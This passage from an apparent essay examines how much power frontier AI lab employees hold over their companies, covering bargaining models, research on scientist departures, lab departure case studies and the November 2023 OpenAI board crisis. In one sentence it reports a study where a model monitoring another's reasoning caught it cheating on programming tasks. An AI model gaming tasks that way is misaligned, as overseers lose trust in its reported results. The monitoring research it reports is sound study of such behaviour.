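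But most of these examples involve people whose employers could manage without them, at least for a while. Sum and colleagues' interviewees included customer support specialists and gig workers as well as engineers. A frontier lab that dismisses someone who can design its training runs may lose months of progress, and a competitor may gain that person's knowledge. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

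Research on other workplaces suggests that scarce skills give workers influence. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) compared 71 reported incidents in which AI harmed workers, such as a lawsuit by Houston schoolteachers over how their district evaluated them. Workers with recognised expertise or a strong position in the job market were more likely to get the problem fixed. Those with neither often had to rely on courts or regulators. These disputes were about harm to the workers themselves, though, and a company may resist much harder when staff ask it to postpone its main product.

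Scarce workers also have to be willing to use their leverage, and some evidence suggests that AI staff are. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. That survey predates the largest pay packages, which give people much more to lose.

The objection is therefore right about most employees, including many who work on safety, but much less convincing about the few who are hardest to replace. Staff's ability to restrain a lab depends largely on whether those few share their safety colleagues' concerns and will take risks to act on them.

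### The objection that staff are self-interested

Staff with enough power to change a decision may want the wrong thing. Much of their pay comes in shares, so they gain when the company grows quickly. If an engineer owns shares worth $5 million and a long safety delay would lower the share price by a tenth, the delay would cost the engineer $500,000, while everybody would share the benefit of a safer model. People also tend to underestimate how strongly money affects their judgement, so the engineer may sincerely conclude that the delay is unnecessary.

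Belfield draws on the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, who described how organised workers can use their control over the supply of labour to raise their own pay, or their collective voice to change how an organisation behaves. AI researchers could do either, because their scarcity gives them bargaining power. Hiring and departures make a lab's staff more likely to favour growth, since people who think the lab is reckless are less likely to join and more likely to leave early.

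The largest display of staff power at a frontier lab fits this objection. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees, who were expecting a tender offer, threatened to leave unless the board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman. Whatever their motives, they used their leverage to defeat the board, which was supposed to supervise him.

Staff sometimes act against their financial interest, however. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political donations went against their leadership's politics and matched those of a direct competitor. Some of Mills's sources thought companies should stop training new models, which would presumably lower the value of any shares they held. A donation is a small sacrifice for someone with millions in equity, and people who donate or talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues.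 But a researcher who is already rich is freer to act on other concerns, and owning shares does not protect anyone from a dangerous model.

Knowing what staff own also helps outsiders judge their demands. A demand that would lower the value of their shares deserves more trust than one that would raise it, just as courts give weight to statements against the speaker's interest. A researcher who asks for a delay is therefore more believable than one who defends a launch. The 2023 threat is poor evidence that Altman's return was good for the public, because his return also protected the value of staff shares.

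### The objection that nobody elected them

Decisions about how fast to develop AI and what an army may do with it affect everyone, but voters did not elect the researchers and cannot remove them. A few hundred very well-paid people, mostly living in the same few cities, are unlikely to share the priorities of the whole public. They could be right about a danger but wrong about how much other people would give up to avoid it, for example by waiting longer for a medical treatment. They or their successors can also use the same power to block projects for bad reasons.

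This worry has already come up in practice. Curi reported that any deal the companies made with the Trump administration would also have to satisfy their top scientists, and a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Altman has made a related point about companies, saying he would rather a democratically elected government have more power than unelected private firms.

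The argument also counts against executives. When staff keep quiet, the decision often falls to a chief executive whom the public did not elect either. At Meta and SpaceX, nobody else has the votes to remove the chief executive against his will. Staff pressure at least means more people have to be persuaded, though staff are a tiny and unusual part of the public.

Refusing to do something is also different from deciding what everyone else must do. Belfield treats employees, management and the government as veto players in the debate over military AI, meaning that all of them must agree before the status quo can change. Employees who refuse to build a weapon may stop their company from building it, but they cannot ban it, and the government can look for someone else to build it. This defence of staff power gets weaker as the number of people who can do the work falls. If only 100 people could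 build a system and all of them refused, the effect would be almost the same as a legal ban.

Some staff use their influence to ask for more public control. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. If the employees are right, they used their influence to help elected legislators set the rules, which is much easier to defend than unelected staff setting the rules themselves.

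Staff organisers have also recognised the limits of their role. When Google employees opposed a censored search engine for China in 2018, two of them wrote that organising against one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan want outside arbitrators to settle such disputes, and describe collective action as an important way to dissent when no arbitrator is available. Staff power is easiest to justify as such a stopgap. It is a poor permanent way to govern AI, and the legitimacy objection is most persuasive when staff obstruct a lawful decision by an elected government.

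### A simple model of a threat to leave

Belfield's definition of bargaining power can be turned into a rough calculation. Suppose staff threaten to leave unless the company changes a decision. The company has a financial reason to concede when

p × D > C,

where p is the chance, in management's opinion, that staff will carry out the threat, D is the damage if they do, and C is the cost of conceding. The formula leaves out pride and principle, and managers may misjudge every number in it. It still helps to explain why some threats succeed and others fail.

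The following numbers are invented. Thirty people run a lab's largest training jobs and want the lab to postpone a release by two months to finish safety tests. The delay would cost the company $150 million. If a few of the thirty leave, their colleagues can cover for them, and each departure costs $10 million. If all thirty leave together, training stops and the company loses $1 billion.

At first, few of them have good offers elsewhere, and each decides alone. Management thinks each has a 5% chance of leaving, so it expects to lose one or two people, at a total cost of about $15 million, and it refuses. Rivals then offer everyone a job and promise to replace the unvested shares they would lose. Each person's chance of leaving rises to 20% and the total expected cost to $60 million, but management still refuses.

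Next, the thirty agree that they will all leave or all stay, and management puts the chance that they leave at 20%. No individual is more likely to leave than before, but the expected damage is now 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, so the company concedes.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Expected damage | Response when conceding costs $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, few outside offers | 30 × 5% × $10 million = $15 million | Refuse |
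| Each decides alone, good outside offers | 30 × 20% × $10 million = $60 million | Refuse |
| All leave or all stay, few outside offers | 5% × $1 billion = $50 million | Refuse |
| All leave or all stay, good outside offers | 20% × $1 billion = $200 million | Concede |
| As above, but with trained replacements | 20% × $400 million = $80 million | Refuse |

In this example, staff need coordination and good outside offers to win. Coordination matters because losing all thirty at once costs the company more than three times as much as losing them separately. Even then, the company can refuse if trained replacements would limit the damage to $400 million.

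Staff who quit lose their unvested shares, so managers have little reason to believe a threat to leave unless staff have outside offers. During the OpenAI crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the dispute.

Employees might begin to coordinate through a conditional pledge, which can be worded so that it binds nobody until a certain number of people have signed. This greatly reduces the risk of acting alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes surveying lab employees to find out whether they would publicly sign some version of such a pledge, with a coordinated work stoppage as the goal. Signing an ordinary open letter is a much smaller commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224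 frontier lab employees who had signed a letter on pacing AI development by the day after it appeared. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it was probably not very risky, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would stop work.

Managers can also dismiss the organisers, which may break up the group, or may anger the others and make them more likely to leave. Conceding may encourage further demands. If managers in the example expected one more demand of the same size and expected to grant that too, conceding would cost them $300 million in total, and they would refuse the first demand even under the coordinated threat.

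Governments can also make it riskier for labs to concede to their staff. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. If staff at another lab ask it to reject the same terms, its managers have to consider that the government might treat the lab similarly.

The model also implies that counting resignations is a bad way to measure staff power. A threat that works produces no departures, because the company gives in first. A wave of resignations may mean that managers didn't believe the threat, or that they believed it and thought the loss was worth it.

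### Questions to ask of any case

The model and the objections suggest four questions for judging a staff campaign:

1. **What did staff want?** A specific demand makes it possible to tell whether they got it. It also matters whether the demand would have helped or hurt them financially.
2. **What could they credibly threaten?** This depends on how many people were involved, how hard they were to replace, what other jobs they could get and whether they had agreed to act together. Staff can also do damage without leaving, for example by embarrassing the company in public.
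3. **What would conceding have cost?** Winning a cheap concession shows much less power than winning an expensive one. Customers, politicians or an accident may also have made the old policy costly to keep, in which case the company might have changed course without any pressure from staff.
4. **Did the change last?** After the Project Maven protests, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge from its public website in February 2025.

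In 2026, a dispute arose at OpenAI over a second $25 million donation that its president, Greg Brockman, had planned to make to Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry and that some of OpenAI's researchers had openly criticised. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that he told staff he no longer planned to give the money and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to trace the politics behind the reversal and credited employees with it.

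The staff's demand was clear and offered them no obvious financial gain. Few people would give up valuable shares over one executive's donation, so the most plausible threat was continued argument and bad publicity. OpenAI lost almost nothing by backing down, and Brockman saved $25 million. The model predicts that even a weak threat can win a concession when the company loses so little by making it, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the same staff could stop a profitable release. Having "no plans" to donate also leaves Brockman free to change his mind before the next election.

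## What happens when key people leave

Departures test the fragility view, that losing a few people sets a lab back badly, against the resilience view, that colleagues and rivals soon make up for the loss.

Comparing a lab before and after a departure is a poor way to choose between these views. People often leave because a project is failing, and such a project would have gone badly even if they had stayed. Economists who study science have avoided this problem by looking at losses unrelated to how the work was going, such as sudden deaths and a political purge.

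### Star scientists who died suddenly

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at American medical schools. They matched nearly all of them with someone of similar career age and publication record whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. Then they compared the two groups:

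effect = (change among bereaved coauthors) − (change among matched coauthors)

For example, if the bereaved group's output fell by 3% while the matched group's rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 8%. Subtracting the matched group's change removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a rise in research funding.

After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output, weighted by how often other scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by 5 to 8%. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that the coauthors kept drawing on the star's last ideas and existing grants for a while. The fall was not significantly larger for close or recent collaborators than for casual ones, but it was for those who worked on topics similar to the star's, which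 suggests that they had lost a source of ideas as well as help with the work.

If AI labs behave similarly, a lab that loses its best researcher could have several good years before anyone notices a difference. A successful release soon after a departure is therefore weak evidence that the person didn't matter. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI labs, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, while members of a training team depend on each other every day. A lab can also hire a replacement, and the person who left may be working for a rival.

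*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared subfields where one of 452 eminent life scientists had died with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the affected subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra articles fully offset the missing ones. Most of the new contributors came from outside the subfield, and their work was disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

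This is good evidence that a field can be resilient even when the people closest to the loss are not. But the researchers warn against applying it to "big science", where equipment costs so much that a handful of large teams do all the work. Frontier AI resembles big science because outsiders lack the hardware to test a better idea at full scale.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some mathematics departments, including Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody because they employed no one the government wanted to remove (Waldinger, 2010).

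In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in departments that lost many colleagues with those who stayed in departments that lost few or none. His records cover all the scientists in those subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department, even very good ones, lowered a scientist's output in the five years after the dismissals began. An earlier version of the paper reported that local colleagues mattered a lot to doctoral students, and that professors depended on good coauthors.

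The departments themselves still suffered. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with wartime bomb damage to university buildings. A 10% loss of human capital (the scientists and their abilities) lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. The remaining scientists seem to have been about as productive as before, but the universities lost what their dismissed colleagues would have produced and struggled to fill the vacancies.

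The comparison with bombing probably overstates the relative importance of people in AI, because a frontier lab depends on its hardware far more than a 1930s mathematics department did. Labs can also recruit from each other, while German universities could not rehire the people the government had banned. The result for doctoral students may apply better to AI labs. Junior staff learn to run large training jobs from senior colleagues, so losing a good teacher might not hurt a lab until the junior staff should have been ready to take over.

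Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* compared American patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The émigrés mostly attracted new researchers to their fields and did little to make established inventors more productive. A well-known AI researcher who changes labs may also attract recruits.

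### Inventors who lost a teammate

*Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) is the study closest to a company's situation. It combined American patent and tax records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared what happened to the two inventors' collaborators.

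Eight years after an inventor died, their collaborators earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by later citations. The gap grew over time and was largest for collaborators who had worked with the inventor extensively. This suggests that people who share several projects learn how to work with each other and can't quickly rebuild that with someone new.

Other inventors at the same company patented slightly more after the death, perhaps because it opened up promotions and resources. This fits Waldinger's finding about German departments and favours the resilience view. A departure that badly disrupts the work of three or four people may have little effect on a lab of thousands.

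Frontier labs are more vulnerable than these averages suggest, for two reasons. The death of an inventor in the top 2% by citations did much more damage, and the people labs compete for are presumably closer to that group than to the average inventor. Patents also usually come from small teams, while hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model and may have to wait if the people running its training leave.

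The value of an established team also helps explain why researchers leave in groups. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye) found that American inventors who relied on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who moved to a new company together became more productive. A group that leaves an AI lab together may therefore be especially useful to its next employer.

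### Releases before and after the main departures

AI labs publish too little for a high-quality study of departures, but their releases give a rough idea of what they could still do after losing people.

| Departures | Last major model before | Major models after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Dario Amodei and 14 others, from December 2020 | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Murati, May to September 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (preview in September 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
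| OpenAI: researchers who joined Meta, summer 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Alibaba: Hui, Lin and Yu of the Qwen team, January to March 2026 | Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |

After every departure in the table, the lab released a better model. That rules out the most extreme version of the fragility view, in which a lab cannot advance without particular people. It doesn't show how much sooner the next model would have arrived if those who left had stayed.

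### The departures that founded Anthropic

The group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic included some of the main creators of GPT-3. Amodei had been vice president of research, and Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI took about 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The longer gap is consistent with the departures having slowed OpenAI down, but the company also rebuilt its training software in those years and designed a new supercomputer with Microsoft. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI spent several months testing and adjusting it. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay the old team would have avoided. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, so the departures clearly didn't stop it from leading the industry.

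OpenAI also rebuilt its safety research fairly quickly. Jan Leike joined in January 2021 and helped lead the work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions by using people's ratings of its answers. The company published the method a year later, and ChatGPT relied on it.

The departures had a much larger effect outside OpenAI than inside it. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had similar valuations. The field became more resilient because it gained another lab that could continue if OpenAI failed. It also gained another competitor in the race, although many of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they were worried about safety.

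### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Four of OpenAI's best-known technical leaders left within five months. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced his departure on May 14, 2024, and started a company called Safe Superintelligence the next month. Jan Leike resigned at almost the same time and joined Anthropic before the end of May. John Schulman, another co-founder, who had led much of the post-training work, joined Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure on September 25, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research.

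OpenAI had previewed o1 less than two weeks earlier. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering, an approach other labs soon adopted. The company produced one of its most influential advances during its worst year for departures. But much of the work on o1 began before those departures, and OpenAI named Sutskever as a contributor. A lab can keep using a researcher's ideas after the researcher leaves, just as scientists can keep using the ideas of a coauthor who has died.

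OpenAI's lead over its rivals did shrink afterwards. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. Menlo had invested in Anthropic, so its estimates may be biased. Google also gained a lot of ground without hiring any of these four people, so rivals might well have caught up even if all four had stayed.

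### The end of the Superalignment team

Safety work at OpenAI seems to have suffered more than model development. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, which would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, days after both men resigned, the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

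Sutskever held two important jobs at OpenAI, and the company handled them differently when he left. It announced Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist the same day. It put Schulman in charge of alignment research but did not keep a separate team with its own leaders and its own claim on computing power. Schulman left within three months.

A likely explanation is that the safety team needed influential people to argue for it. OpenAI would have looked for someone to train its next model whoever was in charge, because it needed a product to sell. The safety team had to compete for the same chips with research that might not produce useful results for years, and it lost its two strongest advocates in one week. Another explanation is that safety research depended more on specialised knowledge that only a few people had. This is less likely, because OpenAI had replaced its safety researchers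 after the Anthropic departures, when far fewer people in the world did such work.

There is some evidence that the team was already losing this competition. Leike wrote after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20%. If so, the resignations were partly a result of the team's decline. Sutskever had also reportedly stayed away from the office since taking part in the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, so the team had effectively lost one of its leaders months before he left.

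OpenAI kept doing safety research. In March 2025, its researchers published a study in which one model read another's written reasoning and caught it cheating on programming tasks. Leike said his new team at Anthropic would work on several of the problems he had studied at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore lost much more than the field did. But when a safety researcher changes labs, the research may continue while the old lab loses a check on its releases.

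### Meta's recruits

Meta started recruiting on a large scale in 2025 after its Llama 4 models, released that April, disappointed many users. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg then named 11 other recruits to the group, seven of whom came from OpenAI. Wired reported that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told colleagues it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something".

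OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six weeks later, but this is weak evidence about the damage because a model so close to release needs few new ideas. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI was still training some of the world's most capable models in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the losses. OpenAI had many other researchers and could hire more, so the case shows that a large lab can absorb such a raid, though a small one might not.

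Meta's results test the opposite question, whether a company can buy its way back to the frontier. By September 2026, when its prominent recruit Andrew Tulloch was about to leave, Meta had launched a new family of models and an assistant called Muse. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch had delayed his departure until the launch succeeded. Meta had built a new team and released models with it in a little over a year, but we can't tell from the launch how much the recruits contributed, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on chips and data centres.

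Recruits may leave before their work repays the cost of hiring them. In 2024 Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Less than two years later he left for OpenAI, in the same week that John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). The effect on the field depends on whether the two men get more done in their new jobs than they would have at Google.

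### Thinking Machines and xAI

Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab, benefited greatly from departures at OpenAI and then lost key people itself. Its founders included Zoph and Schulman, who became chief scientist after only about six months at Anthropic. Investors valued it at $12 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product. Tulloch, another founder, left for Meta that October. In January 2026, Zoph and Luke Metz, also a founder, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz.

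Start-ups are probably the most likely to depend severely on key people. Investors in Thinking Machines had paid mostly for its founders, and the company lacked OpenAI's large staff and its income from hundreds of millions of users. It had released Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, but no large model of its own, so its later work can't be compared with an earlier flagship. Its losses partly reversed OpenAI's, since two of the people who returned to OpenAI had helped start Thinking Machines.

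All 11 of the people who founded xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. Some of the company's difficulties came before most of these departures. Musk had promised the Grok 5 model by the end of 2025, then postponed it to early 2026 while most of the founders were still there. In March 2026 he said that xAI had not got its structure right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. Some of the founders may therefore have left because they or Musk were disappointed with the company's progress.

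### Alibaba's Qwen team

The Chinese technology company Alibaba lost three people from the team behind its Qwen models in early 2026. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding, left in January, according to Caixin Global (2026). Lin Junyang, the technical lead, resigned on March 3, and Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the next day. An investor made an unusually clear prediction, quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, that if the group really left, "Qwen could be delayed by at least six months to a year". A ByteDance executive called Lin "at least a USD 100 million talent". Investors in general seem to have been much less alarmed, since Alibaba's shares fell by 4% that afternoon while the Hong Kong market fell by 2.8%, as Pan and Chen reported for Reuters.

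Alibaba then reorganised its AI work three times in ninety days, according to TMTPost's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代*, a Chinese commentary on the end of the company's "hero era". In June, TMTPost reported, Alibaba merged the unit behind its models with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which reports directly to the chief executive. It later made Dayiheng Liu, a senior researcher, head of the Qwen language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

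Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in a limited preview on November 11 and to all customers five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). That was about nine months after the first Qwen3.5 model. Alibaba had taken almost ten months to get from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 while Lin was still in charge, so the release schedule shows no sign of the delay the investor expected. The new model might have arrived even sooner under Lin, but a delay of a year would have been hard to hide. The model also seems to have been competitive, since Alibaba said it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a leading Chinese rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), though companies choose which test results to publicise.

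The departures may have affected who can use Qwen models more than Alibaba's ability to build them, which apparently did not suffer. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) says Lin had been key since 2024 to releasing Qwen's weights (the parameters, which let other people run and modify a model themselves). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the new model's weights private, unlike those of earlier flagships. Lin's absence is only one possible reason, since a company that has spent heavily on a model also has a motive to charge for it.

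Departures from Alibaba may also have produced a competitor. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a former Qwen engineer launched the company in August. Alibaba has become sensitive to reports of departures. In November it denied that Zhou Hao, the new head of post-training, had left, and said it would sue the publisher of the rumour, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). TMTPost noted that in June it had denied a similar report about its chief scientist, Zhou Jingren. Such rumours are a reason to check reported departures before counting them.

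### Why departures and trouble come together

Selection is the main problem with all these AI cases, because people do not leave at random. They leave because a project is going badly, the company has given their work to someone else, or a rival offers more money. Lin resigned while Alibaba was planning to reorganise its model teams, according to TechNode (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI had divided his job among three executives before he left in 2026. If either company had then done badly, the reorganisation could have caused both the departure and the poor results.

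Other people leave on principle. Some have resigned over military contracts and others, publicly, over safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes public resignations over safety by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports David Robinson's departure from OpenAI. A lab that takes more risks may lose more such people and also release models faster, so an outsider could wrongly conclude that losing safety staff speeds up research.

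Selection can also make a departure look harmless. Rivals bid most for people from successful labs, and a successful lab usually has a strong model nearly ready. This may be why OpenAI released GPT-5 soon after Meta hired away some of its researchers.

Some people also leave just after a launch, which makes it harder to tell whether their departure delayed the next model. Tulloch waited for a launch before leaving Meta, Sutskever left the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and Lin resigned the day after his team released its small Qwen3.5 models. Suppose a lab releases a major model every nine months. If someone resigns at a random time, the next model will come out four and a half months later on average, but if they resign just after a launch, it will come out nine months later. The second departure will seem to have caused a longer delay even if neither had any effect. It is safer to compare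 the whole interval between models with earlier intervals, as in the Qwen case.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the labs' internal schedules from before each departure. If a lab had planned to start a training run in June but started it in September after the person in charge resigned, the three-month delay would be a much better measure of the departure's effect than the release date. Researchers would also need to know who worked on each run, how much computing power it used and whether similar projects at the same lab were delayed too. Those projects would serve as a comparison group, like the matched coauthors in the studies of deaths.

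Absences caused by serious illness or the lottery for American H-1B work visas are especially informative about the effect of losing someone, because they have little to do with a lab's success. The lottery depends partly on chance and can force a researcher to work abroad or leave. A lab could compare teams that lost someone this way with teams whose members got their visas. Few of the people affected would be famous, so the lab would learn more about ordinary researchers than about the leaders of large training runs.

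Contracts that make people wait before joining a competitor would help to measure one lab's loss separately from another's gain. Google DeepMind has used such terms in Britain, in some cases for up to a year, while California generally does not enforce them. If a researcher must wait a year, the old lab loses their work immediately and the new one gains nothing until the year is over. A slowdown at the old lab during that year would show what it had lost, and a sudden improvement at the new lab afterwards would suggest what it had gained.

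Useful evidence of how departures affect safety work would include the share of computing power that safety teams received each month, the number of people on them, and how often the company shortened or skipped a planned test before a release. Release dates are the wrong measure for this work. OpenAI could publish its computing, staffing and testing figures for the year before and the year after it dissolved the Superalignment team. If the team's computing power had already collapsed by early 2024, the resignations were mainly a symptom of that decline, whereas a drop only after Sutskever and Leike left would show that the work had depended on them.

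## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, after almost every employee threatened to leave.

The episode is unusually well documented because of a later lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. He sued the company, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case brought out text messages and memos from the time, as well as sworn testimony. The testimony is weaker evidence because witnesses were recalling events at least two years old, and several had a reputation or a fortune to protect.

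### The board's power and its reasons

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled both. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the non-profit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, including Microsoft, which committed $13 billion over several years. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI's founders had "structured [it] to resist pressure from investors".

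Three of the board's six members in November 2023 were insiders: Altman, Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples.

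Documents from the lawsuit fill in much of what they left out. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in October 2025, part of which is posted on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the board's discussions disappear.

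Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the jury he was honest.

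The memo shows what Sutskever believed in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't spoken to several other people named in it. He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model discussed in the memo, had gone through the safety board. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

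### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and announced it the next day. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman of the board. They expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned. Three more people left that night, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

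Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that he had no warning. Internal documents show that by Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new Microsoft company that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

That weekend OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have let a handful of people combine two leading labs within days, the sort of event that worries people who think the field is fragile.

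OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. In a letter written within days, staff also complained that the board had said this, so this part of his account does not depend on his memory alone.

On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and issued a statement defending its decision. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked how the talks were going, and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad." Microsoft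 then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

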